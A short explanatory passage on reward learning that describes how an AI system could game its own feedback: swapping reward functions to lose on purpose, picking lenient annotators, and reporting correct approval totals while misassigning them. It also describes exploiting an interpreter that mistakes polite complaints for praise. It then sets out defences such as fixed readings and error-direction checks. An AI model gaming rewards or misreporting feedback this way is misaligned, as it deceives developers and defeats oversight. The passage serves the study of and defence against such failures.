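The child can't push the result towards banking, so the learning is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which parent the child asks.

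Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show why this can matter. A system plays white or black depending on a coin toss, and is supposed to earn a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function is still equally likely, so the learning is unriggable. But the system will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

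A system that chooses which annotators to ask can favour lenient ones. A system that interprets its own feedback could also report the correct totals, such as 50 approvals and 50 complaints, while assigning the approvals to whatever behaviour is easiest to produce. Auditing the totals would not reveal this, so the developer has to check individual readings.

The simplest way to prevent the learner from influencing the readings is to fix them before training starts, using an interpreter that gains nothing from them. The learner also shouldn't decide whom to ask or which responses to discard. Developers usually fit the reward model before training the learner against it, which removes most of the learner's opportunity to influence the readings. It regains that opportunity when developers collect new feedback during training, because its behaviour then affects the comments people write.

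A separate interpreter doesn't remove that influence entirely. If the interpreter tends to mistake polite disappointment for praise, the system may learn to produce work that people dislike but comment on politely. The developer should therefore take a new confirmation sample in each round of training, because an interpreter that was accurate on earlier comments may misread comments about the system's new behaviour.

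The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose 18 of 100 readings fail confirmation. If the interpreter is equally likely to err in either direction, about nine of those errors should raise the system's reward and nine should lower it. Sixteen or more would raise it in fewer than one in 1,000 such samples. A developer who found 16 or more such errors should stop training on the readings, even though the confirmation rate is still 82%.
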